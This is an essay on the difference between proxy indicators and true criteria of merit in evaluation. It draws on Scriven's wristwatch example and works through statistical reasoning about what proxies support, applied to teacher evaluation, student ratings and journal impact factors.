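# Proxy indicators and true criteria of merit in evaluation

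## Criteria of merit, indicators and the relevance requirement

Evaluation is finding out how good something is, as when a consumer magazine tests washing machines, a committee chooses between job applicants, or a regulator decides whether to approve a drug. The qualities that make a thing good of its kind are its *criteria of merit*. These are often slow, expensive or impossible to test, so evaluators use *indicators*, or proxies, which are easier to test and tend to accompany the criteria. Examples include the brand of a watch, a laboratory value in a drug trial, and an AI model's score on a standard set of questions.

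The philosopher Michael Scriven, one of the main theorists of evaluation, held that a list for judging merit should contain only criteria, however well an indicator correlates with them. He also admitted that indicators are sometimes all an evaluator can get. The two positions are compatible, but they leave open what a person may conclude from an indicator alone.

Scriven's *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation* defines evaluation as determining merit, worth or significance. Merit is quality, while worth is value to somebody, so an excellent watch may be worth little to a person who already owns three. To judge merit, an evaluator needs both what Scriven (1999), in *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, calls factual premises, such as "this watch loses ten seconds a month", and value premises, such as "a good watch keeps accurate time". Value premises can come from law, ethics, professional standards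 or a study of what people need. They can also come from the definition of a good thing of its kind, which is where most criteria of merit come from.

### The criteria-of-merit checklist

To judge merit systematically, an evaluator writes down the criteria. Scriven's *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (2000) sorts checklists by their function. A laundry list only helps people remember things. A pilot's preflight list also fixes an order, because an instrument must be zeroed before its reading is of any use. The most important kind for evaluation is the criteria-of-merit checklist, or "comlist" as Scriven calls it, which lists the qualities that count towards merit in things of one kind. Judges at a barbecue championship in Kansas City use one that gives equal weight to appearance, tenderness and taste.

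People often use a list of criteria by giving each criterion a weight, scoring each candidate on each criterion, multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. Scriven regards this arithmetic as invalid in general, and points out that the importance of a criterion can change along its range, so that an improvement near the minimum matters a great deal and the same improvement higher up hardly matters. The list is still useful without the arithmetic, because a judge who considers each quality separately is less prone to the halo effect, in which one admired feature influences the judgement of all the others, and to seeing what they hoped to see in a mass of data.

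Scriven sets seven requirements for a comlist:

1. The items are criteria, not mere indicators.
2. The list is complete, with no significant criterion missing.
3. The items do not overlap, so that scoring counts nothing twice.
4. Items at the same level of the list have roughly the same generality.
5. The items are clear enough to apply.
6. The list is concise, with no superfluous items.
7. Each item is confirmable, meaning that someone can measure it or reliably infer it.

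Scriven calls the first of these crucial and spends most of the explanation on it. Scriven does not name it, but "relevance requirement" is a convenient name. Under this requirement, a list for judging merit may contain only criteria of merit, so an indicator does not belong on it, however closely it correlates with merit. The name could be confused with "relevance" in *The six criteria*, a widely used list from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for judging aid programmes and other interventions. The other five criteria are coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. An evaluator checks the OECD's relevance criterion by finding out whether the programme is doing the right things, whereas the relevance requirement is a rule about which items any such list may contain.

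### The wristwatch

Scriven explains the rule with the example of someone shopping for a wristwatch. The shopper can rely on a brand name or a knowledgeable friend, or can work out what a good watch has to do and then find out which watches do it. Scriven settles on seven criteria for the second approach. A good watch is accurate, readable, durable, comfortable, easy to adjust for fit, easy to set, and autonomous, meaning it seldom needs batteries, cleaning or repair.

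Scriven gives a standard and a reason for most of these criteria. Accuracy matters because the wearer wants to know the time, and because an inaccurate watch causes worry and needs frequent resetting. Scriven's minimum is an error of no more than a minute a month, though a minute a year would be a fair limit for a watch described as good by modern standards. A durable watch survives a fall of four feet onto a wooden floor or three feet onto tile, and keeps out heavy rain. Scriven concedes that gathering such data for several brands takes real work.

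The alternative is a list of indicators, and its first item might be "made by Rolex" or by a similar prestige maker. This is easy to verify because an authorised dealer will guarantee it in writing with a serial number. Scriven roughly equates the indicator's validity with its correlation with the whole cluster of criteria, and he judges that correlation to be low. According to Scriven, Rolex watches achieve less than a quarter of what is easily achievable in accuracy, durability and readability at night, and cost several times to dozens of times as much as a competitive brand.

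Scriven cites no test results for those figures and last revised the paper in 2007, so they serve better as an illustration than as a finding about watches. The figures also depend heavily on which watches are compared. Scriven compares mechanical watches with quartz ones and with radio-controlled ones that cost under thirty dollars and drift by less than a second a century. Among mechanical watches alone, the brand might be a much better guide. The validity of "Made by Rolex" as an indicator therefore depends on the population, and anyone who quotes a correlation has to say which population it comes from and how they mean to use it.

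Whether something is a criterion or an indicator can also depend on the purpose. Scriven grants that if a buyer cares only about how a gift watch will look to others, a guarantee that it is a genuine Rolex is enough, because prestige is then part of what the buyer wants. He classes prestige, along with affordability and looks, as "personal criteria", which individual buyers may add to the core list. A professional evaluator, who is not buying the product, reports on the core criteria.

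The distinction is harder to see when the indicator is closely related to the criterion. In *Key Evaluation Checklist*, Scriven (2004) lists utility as one criterion for judging evaluation reports. Utility here means being usable, and Scriven rates actual use by the client as at best a weak indicator of it. A client can ignore a usable report, and a report that the client rejected may have its effect years later.

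### How to find criteria and test a list

Scriven advises identifying the criteria of merit for a thing of kind X by working out which properties are part of what "a good X" means to an expert on Xs. Sometimes any competent speaker of the language is expert enough. Everybody knows, for example, what counts as a good effort at washing the dishes. More often, identifying the criteria takes special knowledge. A person can know what a health clinic is without knowing what equipment a good one needs, and those needs change as medicine changes. A list of criteria can therefore go out of date, as lists for watches did when quartz movements raised the accuracy that a buyer could reasonably expect.

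Knowing what makes something an X is different from knowing what makes it a good X. Being small enough to wear on the wrist helps make an object a wristwatch but does little to make it a good one. In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven gives the example that a good apple has no worms or bruises, though neither is part of the definition of an apple. On this account, "good" refers to a different set of properties for each kind of thing, rather than to a further property that apples, clinics and arguments share, and people learn those sets one kind at a time.

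Criteria are connected to merit by meaning, but only loosely. Scriven holds that most everyday concepts are clusters of properties, few of which are strictly necessary. A watch can be uncomfortable and still be good. Some failures are fatal, and for those an evaluator sets a "bar", a minimum that must be met regardless of strengths elsewhere. This way of thinking about criteria owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who distinguished criteria from symptoms. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, finding the bacillus is a criterion of angina, and an inflamed throat is only a symptom, something that experience has shown to accompany it. In *Criteria*, a dissertation on Wittgenstein's use of the word, Caraway places the relation between a criterion and what it is a criterion of somewhere between entailment and the simple inductive evidence that a symptom supplies.

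To test a draft list of criteria, Scriven has the evaluator try to describe a thing that has every property on the list but still lacks something that high merit would require. Scriven's first draft for watches listed accuracy, a readable dial, durability, comfort and an adjustable band. A watch could satisfy all five and still be a problem for an owner who flies between time zones, because some models are almost impossible to reset without the instruction book. Scriven therefore added "easily settable". Scriven says that at least one minor loophole remains, and does not settle whether a luminous dial belongs under readability or whether standards of design should count at all. Conditions that apply to every consumer product, such as not poisoning the owner, are assumed and not listed.

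These cases test whether a list is complete. The same method also shows whether an item belongs on the list, though Scriven does not spell this out. We imagine a watch that does well on everything, change one property and see whether the watch is now worse. If it becomes hard to set, it is worse, so ease of setting belongs on the list. If only the maker's name on the dial changes, the watch still tells the time, survives a fall and sits on the wrist as before, so the brand does not belong.

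Both tests rely on the judgement of people who know the subject. This causes no problem for watches, but experts on teaching or social programmes may disagree about what "good" includes, and calling a criterion "part of the meaning" can then hide a real dispute. Scriven's own list for judging teachers went through more than thirty revisions.

### Why indicators stay off the list

Scriven objects to indicators mainly because they rest on an assumption. A shopper who relies on a brand assumes that the brand goes with merit, which is what a proper evaluation would test. An evaluator reporting on the quality of a product or programme can hardly take that for granted, and Scriven thinks such an evaluator must use criteria for at least the principal things under evaluation. Scriven used the same rule to argue against rating teachers by their teaching style.

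The other complaint is that indicators can be corrupted. Once people learn that an evaluator is using an indicator for something important, they find ingenious ways to fake their score on it. Economists and AI researchers call a closely related problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or programs select for it.

Two further reasons for leaving the brand off the list follow from the rest of Scriven's paper, though Scriven does not list them as such. First, if the brand is on the list because it goes with accuracy, and accuracy is on the list too, then accuracy counts twice, which the third requirement forbids. If the brand does not go with anything else on the list, it adds something that has no bearing on merit. Second, Scriven values comlists because they identify the areas of performance that need attention, and an indicator does not help with that.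 A manufacturer can do something about watches that are hard to read at night, but not about the fact that its watches are not Rolexes.

Scriven nevertheless warns against looking down on indicators. Evaluators often can check indicators but not the criteria themselves, and even when they can check both, the indicators may be much easier or cheaper to check. The relevance requirement therefore lets evaluators use indicators but excludes indicators from the list that defines merit, so that an evaluator who has checked only an indicator cannot report the result as a finding on a criterion.

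### Whether anyone can fake a criterion

Scriven goes further and says that nobody can fake a score on a criterion of merit the way people fake indicators, because a criterion is "valid by definition". This seems half right. Manufacturers cannot change whether accuracy counts towards merit in a watch, because that depends on what "a good watch" means. But whether a particular watch is accurate is a question of fact. Somebody has to measure it, and the manufacturer may be able to influence both the instrument and the occasion.

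Swiss observatories used to run annual accuracy contests for watches, and a certificate from one of them was a great distinction. The auction house Antiquorum notes that by the end of the nineteenth century the Swiss industry was making millions of watches a year, and that makers built and adjusted a tiny fraction of them especially for the contests at Geneva and Neuchâtel. According to the watch site Coronet, many of the certified watches had large balance wheels and a slow beat, and often took years to develop. This was not cheating, and the winning watches really were accurate. The observatories tested the criterion itself, accuracy, but only in the watches entered. The certificate was only an indicator of the accuracy of the watches the firm sold in shops, which had received no such care.

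Scriven's other writing also softens the claim. *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation* describes the evaluator's first step as breaking down the idea of a good clinic or policy into criteria, which the evaluator can then tie to "empirical indicators for field investigation". The seventh requirement for a comlist likewise allows criteria that an evaluator can only infer. So even the strict approach uses some kind of indicator. For example, dropping a watch four feet onto a wooden floor tests only a small sample of the accidents that a durable watch survives, and a maker who knew the exact test could reinforce the case against that fall alone.

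The drop test still differs from the brand name, because it is evidence about one criterion, durability, which stays on the list as the thing to find out, while the brand name replaces the whole list. If a maker games the drop test, a tester can drop the watch at another angle or send it out with a postman for a year, because it remains clear what the test was for. Counterfeiters do fake the brand name, and Scriven mentions that an amateur is easily taken in. But a genuine Rolex can also be a poor watch, and then the indicator is present and the dealer's guarantee is true even though the merit is missing, so there is often no false measurement to uncover. "Valid by definition" is best read as a claim about which qualities belong on the list, since measurements of those qualities can still be wrong or gamed.

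### What follows from a proxy

With a direct test the reasoning is short. A good watch keeps accurate time, this watch stayed within ten seconds over a month of ordinary wear, and so, as far as accuracy goes, it is a good watch. A person who knows only that the watch is a Rolex needs three more premises to get near the same conclusion:

- The correlation is real: in some population that someone has examined, watches of this brand do tend to be more accurate than others.
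- It holds for this item: the watch is a typical member of that population and not, say, a counterfeit or a jewellery model.
- Nothing has disturbed it since: the maker has not begun to live off its name, and its rivals have not overtaken it.

The last premise is the easiest to forget. Scriven mocks Rolex for advertising an official chronometer certificate whose standard dates from before quartz and is far looser than what cheap watches now achieve. Improvements in watches can change what the certificate indicates even if its standard stays the same. Even when all three premises are true, they support only the weaker conclusion that the watch is probably accurate, or more likely to be accurate than one picked at random.

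When the proxy is a graded score and its correlation with merit, *r*, is known, we can calculate how much weaker the conclusion is. Suppose both quantities are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and are jointly normal, meaning that a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud, densest in the middle. Items with proxy score *z* then have an expected merit of *rz*, and their merit varies around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), by the formulas in the textbook chapter *Bivariate Normal distributions*.

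Take a correlation of 0.6, which many fields would consider respectable, and an item that scores 2 on the proxy, better than about 98% of its kind. Its expected merit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. For its merit to be 2 or more, it would have to lie a full 0.8 above expectation, which is exactly one remaining standard deviation, and the chance of that is about 16%. The same calculation for other correlations, always with a proxy score of 2, gives these figures:

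| Correlation | Expected merit | Remaining standard deviation | Chance that merit is 2 or more | Chance that merit is below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 7% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 16% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 32% | under 0.01% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the proxy is quite good evidence that the item is better than average but poor evidence that it is outstanding. A buyer who wants to avoid poor items could reasonably rely on it, but a judge who has to certify excellence could not, since five out of six items with that score would fall short of the level it suggests. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about two in three fall short. At any correlation below 1, an item with an above-average score is more likely than not to have less merit than its score suggests. This is one form of regression to the mean. The textbook's example is a group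 of students with a reading score of 700, about 1.3 standard deviations above average. If reading and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.7, these students' mathematics scores average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

The formulas also apply to a noisy test of a criterion, where *r* is the correlation between the measurement and the quality itself. A well-validated proxy can therefore be better evidence than a careless direct test, such as timing a watch for a single afternoon. However, the evaluator can raise the direct test's correlation by timing the watch for a month, while checking the dealer's guarantee more carefully will not make the brand a better guide to accuracy.

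All of these figures assume the three premises. A correlation of 0.6 from last decade's watches is weak evidence about this year's if makers have since learned to optimize for the score. The assumption about the elliptical cloud does not follow from each quantity being normally distributed on its own. The textbook chapter shows this with an artificial case in which a coin toss decides whether the second quantity equals the first or its negative. Each is normally distributed, but a plot of the pairs forms an X. Real proxies are seldom so strange, but one that tracks merit well among ordinary items and hardly at all among the best could still show a good correlation overall. The expected merit of a top scorer would then be lower than *rz*, and the error would affect the items that an evaluator is most likely to pick.

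## Teachers judged by their teaching style

In the 1980s many US states began to score schoolteachers on how they behaved in the classroom. Researchers had found that some behaviours, such as asking frequent questions, tended to go with better learning. States listed such behaviours on observation forms and used the total scores in decisions about pay and promotion. Scriven argued that these systems were invalid even if the research behind them was sound. His argument applies the relevance requirement to people, but it goes further than the argument about watches because he also claimed that a correlate becomes worthless once an evaluator has better data.

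### Florida's observation form

Florida's legislature approved a merit-pay plan, the Master Teacher Program, in 1983. *Moratorium on Pay Plan Is Demanded in Florida* (Currence, 1985) describes how it worked. Teachers who wanted the $3,000 bonus had to pass an examination in their subject and score in the top quarter of the state on a classroom evaluation. A school district administrator sat in on a lesson with a one-page form that listed 20 "effectiveness indicators" and 18 "ineffectiveness indicators", and made a mark every time the teacher did one of them. Beginning class promptly, asking questions and reviewing the material counted in a teacher's favour, while vague or scrambled talk, disorganised handling of materials and "nonacademic questions" counted against them. At least two evaluators observed each teacher, and a machine scored the forms.

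The state wanted to reward good teaching, and a large part of good teaching is getting pupils to learn. Medley (1990), in *Improving Teaching Through the Assessment Process*, defines teacher effectiveness as the portion of a pupil's learning that comes from the teacher's performance, and explains why evaluators did not measure it directly. They would have had to measure everything else that affects learning, separate out the teacher's share statistically, and find defensible measures of progress towards the important goals of education. Medley thought this too difficult and expensive for anything except research. The results would also arrive late, when the teacher was already a candidate for tenure, and would not show what an ineffective teacher should change. Counting behaviours was much cheaper, and it was less subject to administrators' personal preferences than the informal judgements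 it replaced.

The first results came out in May 1985 and were very uneven. In Baker County, 20 of the 31 teachers evaluated reached the top quarter, while in another district only 4 of 50 did. Florida's Teacher of the Year did not score high enough, nor did any of the 50 teachers evaluated at Terry Parker High School in Jacksonville, a school the US Education Department had honoured the summer before. If each of those 50 had an independent one-in-four chance of reaching the top quarter, the chance of none reaching it would be about one in 1.8 million. Ralph Turlington, the state's education commissioner, thought the differences were too large to come from chance or from the teachers, and suspected that districts had applied the form differently. Donovan Peterson, who helped develop the form, told Currence that substantial evidence supported its reliability and validity.

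Better training of evaluators might have fixed the unevenness, but Scriven's objection would have applied equally to a form that every district used the same way.

### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1988), in *The New Crisis in Teacher Evaluation*, lists the behaviours that such systems favoured, among them high eye contact, frequent questions, structured presentations, positive reinforcement and the use of multimedia. Together they define a teaching style, and Scriven holds that any reference to style is improper in evaluating a teacher. The argument has four steps:

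1. Style is evidence about a group. A study that links frequent questions to learning establishes that teachers who ask many questions do better on average, which leaves open how well this particular teacher does.
2. Employers should judge individuals on their own records. Even if women are on average less strong than men, an employer hiring luggage handlers should give each applicant a strength test or a trial period, and should not use the applicant's sex.
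3. Doing a teacher's duties well is good teaching, and does not merely go with it. The duties include being punctual, providing sound content and giving grades that match the quality of the work. Evaluators can find them in job descriptions, mission statements and the obligations implicit in the role, so they need no correlational study.
4. Once an evaluator has the better data, the correlate becomes "completely irrelevant", and adding it in cannot improve the decision.

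Scriven allows an exception for emergencies. The officers of a sinking ship may have to fill the lifeboats by the rule of women and children first because they have no time to find a better one. Personnel officers do have time, so he thinks that if one claims to have no better data than style indicators, that is normally grounds for dismissing him.

The luggage example is persuasive partly because sex and teaching style are so different. Asking questions is something a teacher does, and it may be part of how pupils learn, so watching a teacher question a class has something in common with watching an applicant lift a suitcase. Scriven could reply that a good average effect guarantees nothing in a particular classroom, since a teacher whose questions make pupils think can get the same tally as one whose questions fill the time.

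The argument also depends on a sharper distinction between group evidence and individual evidence than there is. A strength test is evidence about an applicant only because people who pass it can generally handle luggage, and a teacher's record last year predicts next year's only because teachers' records tend to persist. Both inferences also rely on correlations across people. The strength test is better evidence than the applicant's sex because it tests something much closer to the work, but this is a difference of degree.

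### Student ratings and a correlation of 1.0

Scriven applied the same reasoning to student evaluations of teaching (SETs), the questionnaires in which college students rate their lecturers. In a May 2004 message to a mailing list for evaluators, reproduced in *Setting Straight the Scirven Stance on SET's* (Hake, 2004), he wrote that student ratings could not be valid indicators for evaluating teaching even if their correlation with learning was 1.0. He admitted that most people find this hard to accept, and asked them to consider a hypothetical state civil service in which 136 women have held senior administrative posts and none has succeeded. He assumed that the service could not legitimately use this fact to exclude the next female candidate.

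That case is a poor test of the claim, though most readers will probably agree with him about it. The correlation between sex and success would be 1.0 only if every man had succeeded. A run of 136 failures is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an underlying success rate of up to about 2%. If hostile colleagues had caused the failures, the record would poorly predict how a woman would do under better conditions.

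In the message that Hake reproduced, Scriven also wrote that evaluators cannot judge individuals on group characteristics "when you can get better indicators", such as a track record or the gain between tests at the start and end of a course. This qualification is hard to reconcile with his claim. At a correlation of 1.0, the formula for the remaining standard deviation gives √(1 − 1²) = 0. An evaluator could then work out each lecturer's learning gains exactly from the ratings, and no better indicator of those gains could exist. So Scriven's condition for rejecting the ratings would not be met in the case he used to reject them. His claim may still be true as a statement about what good teaching consists of, since nobody teaches well *by* getting high ratings. But it is false as a statement about what an evaluator could infer about learning from the ratings in the population where the correlation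 holds.

The correlation between real ratings and students' performance is far below 1.0. *Student Evaluations of Teaching are Not Valid*, which the psychologist John W. Lawrence wrote for the American Association of University Professors, cites a 2016 review by Nate Kornell and Hannah Hausman. Across six earlier research syntheses, ratings accounted for between 0 and 18% of the variance in students' performance. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the highest correlation was about 0.42. Kornell and Hausman also reviewed two studies that assigned students to classes at random and followed them into the next course. In both, students whose first lecturer had received low ratings tended to do better later. One possible explanation is that skilled teachers make a course difficult in ways that students dislike but that help them in the long run.

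Scriven wanted colleges to keep asking students about their teachers. Students are often the only witnesses to whether a lecturer arrives on time, keeps office hours, returns work quickly and explains the grades. Their answers to those questions report how the lecturer performed a duty, and do not have to correlate with anything else. In *Student Ratings Offer Useful Input to Teacher Evaluations*, Scriven (1995) objects to most forms in common use because of their questions and how colleges administer them. Many include a question about whether the course was one of the best the student has taken, and some colleges let instructors collect the forms that rate them. Yet his list of nine possible sources of validity includes the correlation with learning gains and students' ability to report whether a teacher is enthusiastic or asks many questions. His 1988 rule would exclude both as grounds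 for a decision about an individual.

### Whether better data make a correlate irrelevant

Scriven claims that a direct record of a teacher's work *screens off* the teacher's style, meaning that style adds no information about merit once we know the record. We can check this claim with some arithmetic.

Suppose that teachers fall into two groups by style. Merit averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and has a variance of 1 within each group (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). One teacher from each group takes the same direct test of merit, and both score 1. The test has no bias, but each score is the teacher's merit plus a random error. If merit and error are normally distributed, the best estimate of a teacher's merit lies between the group average and the score:

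estimate = group average + *w* × (score − group average)

The weight *w* is the variance of merit within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With an error variance of 1, *w* is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The estimate for the teacher from group A is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and for the teacher from group B it is 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 1.0. The two teachers have identical records, but their estimates differ by half a standard deviation because of their styles.

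With an error variance of 0.1, *w* rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the estimates are about 0.91 and 1.0. An evaluator could reduce the error variance to 0.1 by averaging ten independent tests of the first kind, because averaging *n* such tests divides the error variance by *n*.

| Tests averaged | Error variance | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Chance that the group B teacher is better |
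|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 53% |

Scriven is therefore right when a teacher's record is free of noise, because style then adds no information, and it adds almost none when the record is very good. When the record is noisy, style does add information, and an evaluator who treats the two teachers in the first row as equal ignores it. This assumes that the evaluator has the right group averages. If the averages come from another decade or a different kind of school, adding style to the record could make the estimate worse.

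The part of the argument that holds up is mainly about fairness. The teacher from group A scored the same as the other teacher but gets a lower estimate because of the results of other teachers with a similar style. If a bonus or a job depends on the estimate, that teacher has a reasonable complaint, even if the arithmetic is correct. The complaint is weaker when little is at stake, for instance when a principal is deciding whose lessons to visit next. It is also weaker for style than for sex or race, because teachers can change their style. But pressing them all to adopt one style has a drawback if, as Medley suspects, no single way of teaching in a given situation is best for every teacher.

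Scriven wrote that evaluators could not use these indicators primarily because doing so was logically and scientifically incorrect, and that the ethical and legal faults followed from that. The worked example suggests that the ethical objection may be more fundamental, since it can hold even when the alternative data are too poor to support the scientific one.

### The reply, and evaluation by duties

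Peterson and two colleagues replied to Scriven in 1990. They found it hard to see how the teaching profession could benefit from disregarding sound research with consistent findings. They also thought Scriven was inconsistent, because he had challenged the validity of research-based systems in 1987 and then proposed in 1988 that schools evaluate teachers by their duties. His duties model seemed to them to rest on well-accepted results from the same research. Scriven returned to the dispute in *Can research-based teacher evaluation be saved?* (1990), in the same volume of the journal.

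Florida's form gave a mark for starting the lesson promptly, and punctuality is also one of Scriven's duties, but the reasons differ. Florida counted prompt starts because they correlated with learning. If a new study found no such correlation, Florida would lose its reason for counting them, but teachers would still have a duty to start on time. If a new study found no correlation for frequent questions, nobody would have any reason left to count them. So the charge of inconsistency does not quite succeed, because a behaviour can correlate with learning and also be a duty.

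The charge does point to a weakness in Scriven's third step, though. He says that performing the duties *well* is good teaching, but people often need research to find out what that involves. Doctors have a duty to treat patients competently, and they learn from trials which treatments are competent. Teachers similarly have a duty to teach reading competently, and they can't learn what that involves from a job description.

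The word "well" also makes measurement difficult. In *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Berliner (2018) looks back on fifty years of thinking about teacher evaluation. He is sympathetic to Scriven's approach but regards fulfilling the duties as necessary but not sufficient for excellence. An evaluator can easily check whether a teacher returned a test reasonably promptly, but judging whether the comments on it were appropriate is much harder. Evaluation by duties can identify adequate teachers and those who need help or perhaps dismissal, but Florida was trying to identify the best quarter. Berliner adds that the approach is comparatively cheap but never seems to catch on.

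### Pupils' test-score gains

American policy turned instead to students' gains on tests, which Scriven had named in 2004 as better evidence than ratings. *The sizzle and fizzle of teacher evaluation in the United States* (Gitomer and Marshall, 2023) describes how the federal government set up Race to the Top in 2009, a $4.35 billion programme for which states had to compete. Their plans had to make growth in pupils' achievement a significant factor in evaluating teachers, and use the evaluations in decisions about pay, tenure and removal. According to Education Week (2019), the number of states that required data on pupils' growth in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 by 2015.

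The best-known method was value-added modelling, which the statistician William Sanders developed. The model uses pupils' scores from earlier years to predict their scores this year, and attributes the difference between the actual and predicted scores to the teacher. The method was attractive because it seemed fair. Earlier scores were supposed to account for poverty, ability and everything else that a teacher does not control, leaving only the teacher's own contribution.

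Berliner's main objection is that teachers account for very little of the variation in test scores. The American Statistical Association put their share at between 1 and 14%. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because an evaluator averages scores over a class. Suppose that teachers account for 10% of the variance in pupils' scores and that the other 90% is independent from one pupil to the next. In a class of 25, the error variance of the average is 0.9/25 = 0.036, while the variance between teachers is 0.1. The class average would then correlate at about 0.86 with the teacher's effect, which is better than most proxies.

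But the other 90% is not independent, because pupils in one class share a school and often a neighbourhood. An influence that the whole class shares does not average out, however large the class. Models that use earlier scores should remove much of this influence, but Gitomer and Marshall cite several studies in which the models did not remove enough. Estimates favoured teachers whose pupils already had high scores. A teacher's results in reading could depend partly on how well another teacher taught the same pupils mathematics. Some estimates changed dramatically when researchers used a different statistical technique or achievement test.

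Federal law required annual tests only in reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8, so most states let other teachers meet the requirement with targets that schools or districts set locally. Some teachers' evaluations included results from subjects they did not teach. Berliner adds that no test developer has checked whether good instruction improves scores on the items, and that high stakes encourage excessive test preparation and even cheating.

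Test-score gains and classroom observation hardly agree, though they should if both measured good teaching. In a large study funded by the Gates Foundation, four observation instruments had correlations between 0.12 and 0.34 with value-added scores in mathematics, and three had correlations of about 0.1 with those in reading. Other studies that Berliner reviews found correlations between 0.09 and roughly 0.40. Berliner concludes that at least one of the two methods does not measure what its users think it does.

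Noise could explain some of this. Two measures of the same quality would have a correlation of only 0.5 if half the variance in each were due to random error. But when one group of researchers pooled three years of value-added scores to reduce noise, the correlations with observation fell from about 0.2 to about 0.14. If noise in the value-added scores were the main problem, the correlations should have risen. Berliner's conclusion therefore looks broadly right, though we cannot tell from these figures which of the two methods is more at fault.

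In 2015 a new education law barred the federal government from prescribing how states evaluate teachers, and by 2019 the number of states that required growth data had fallen to 34, according to Education Week. Gitomer and Marshall judge that the policy mostly failed to raise achievement. They make an exception for Washington, D.C., where a much better-funded and more comprehensive reform brought significant changes to the schools. By contrast, the National Council on Teacher Quality's survey *State of the States 2022* lists only seven states, counting Washington, D.C., that did not require classroom observation.

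Scriven had asked for gains on *valid* tests, so the failure of these measures does not refute him. But it does count against the idea that a record is direct evidence simply because it concerns one individual. A value-added score is assigned to one teacher, but it is inferred from students' test performance, and its error is large enough that other evidence about the teacher, including evidence of style, may improve the evaluation.

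The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards seems to get more trustworthy evidence from its extensive assessment of teaching, which costs around $2,500 per candidate. An independent study of 600,000 elementary pupils in North Carolina found that teachers who passed raised their pupils' achievement about 7% more than teachers who tried and failed. Berliner, who helped to inspire the assessment, still calls such performance tests a proxy for the skills people associate with competence.

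### What a style score supports

A style score may reflect the days of the visits rather than how the teacher usually teaches, because specific classroom behaviours vary a good deal from day to day. In one study that Berliner cites, observers needed nine visits of at least three hours each to reach a reliability of 0.70 in measuring how often pupils failed to answer a teacher's questions. (Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between teachers.) Two visits, which is all that Florida required, would give a reliability of about 0.34 by the standard Spearman–Brown formula for combining repeated measurements. Teachers who know that an evaluator is present can also teach a better lesson than usual, and Medley thinks they have every right to.

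Nobody has measured the correlation between teaching style and merit as a whole, but the correlations between observation and test-score gains give a rough idea of what to expect. If the correlation is 0.2 and the data form the same elliptical cloud as in the earlier calculations, about 33% of the teachers in the top quarter for style would also be in the top quarter for merit, compared with 25% of teachers picked at random. The true correlation could well be higher, since errors in the test-score gains lower the measured one, but even at 0.4 the figure would be only about 43%.

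A high style score alone therefore suggests that a teacher is somewhat more likely than average to be effective. A principal can use it to decide which classrooms to visit again or to start a conversation about a lesson, but not to identify master teachers. At either correlation, more than half of the teachers who scored in Florida's top quarter on the form would have been outside the top quarter in merit.

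## Research articles judged by the journal that published them

Universities and funders often judge scientists' articles by the journals that published them. Like teaching style, the journal is evidence about a group, but the statistical case for using it is much stronger. Teachers can ask frequent questions without anyone first checking how well they teach, whereas editors, and usually outside reviewers, examine an article before a journal publishes it. Publication in the journal therefore already reflects somebody's judgement of that particular article.

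### The journal impact factor

The best-known measure of a journal's standing is the *journal impact factor*, which the data company Clarivate publishes every year. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines the figure for 2025 as follows:

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (number of articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

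A journal with 1,015 articles and reviews and 4,806 citations has an impact factor of 4,806/1,015, or about 4.7. The numerator includes citations to editorials and letters, but the denominator excludes the editorials and letters themselves. Clarivate's help page *Journal Impact Factor (JIF)* therefore describes the figure as "not a strict mathematical average".

Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher devised the impact factor to help them choose journals for a citation index. Clarivate warns in its guide that the impact factor does not reflect the citation performance of individual articles.

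### Why committees rely on the journal

A committee wants to know how good the article is. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, judges this by originality, significance and rigour. Significance is especially hard to judge early, because it depends partly on what other researchers later do with the work. Citations take years to accumulate, and a committee appointing a young researcher often has to judge articles published in the last year or two.

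Expert reading is faster but takes a lot of labor. More than 1,000 specialists scored the submissions to the 2021 REF, and at least two of them reviewed each article (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?*, 2022). A university with a hundred applicants for one post can rarely do the same. The impact factor is available on the day the article comes out and takes seconds to look up.

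### The skewness objection and the San Francisco Declaration

The standard objection is that a few articles receive most of a journal's citations. Per Seglen found in 1992 that typically 15% of a journal's articles account for half of its citations. Those articles average 3.3 times the journal's mean (0.5/0.15), and the rest average 0.59 times the mean (0.5/0.85). Stephen Curry concluded in *sick of impact factors* (2012) that 85% of a journal's articles have fewer citations than its impact factor suggests. Seglen's figure does not quite imply this, because some of the 85% could still be above the mean. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, his figure implies that about 30% of the articles are above the mean. The objection still holds, since an article picked at random would probably have fewer citations than the journal's average.

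DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (2013), written by a group of editors and publishers who met in San Francisco in December 2012, lists the skewed distribution of citations within journals first among the faults of impact factors. It also lists that impact factors depend on the field and mix research papers with reviews, that editors can manipulate them, and that the underlying data were not open to the public.

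The declaration has 18 recommendations. The first is not to use journal-based metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", to assess a scientist's contributions, or in hiring, promotion or funding decisions. Under the others, funders and universities should state their criteria and make clear that an article's content matters much more than where it appeared. Researchers on committees should judge by content, and publishers should greatly reduce their emphasis on the impact factor.

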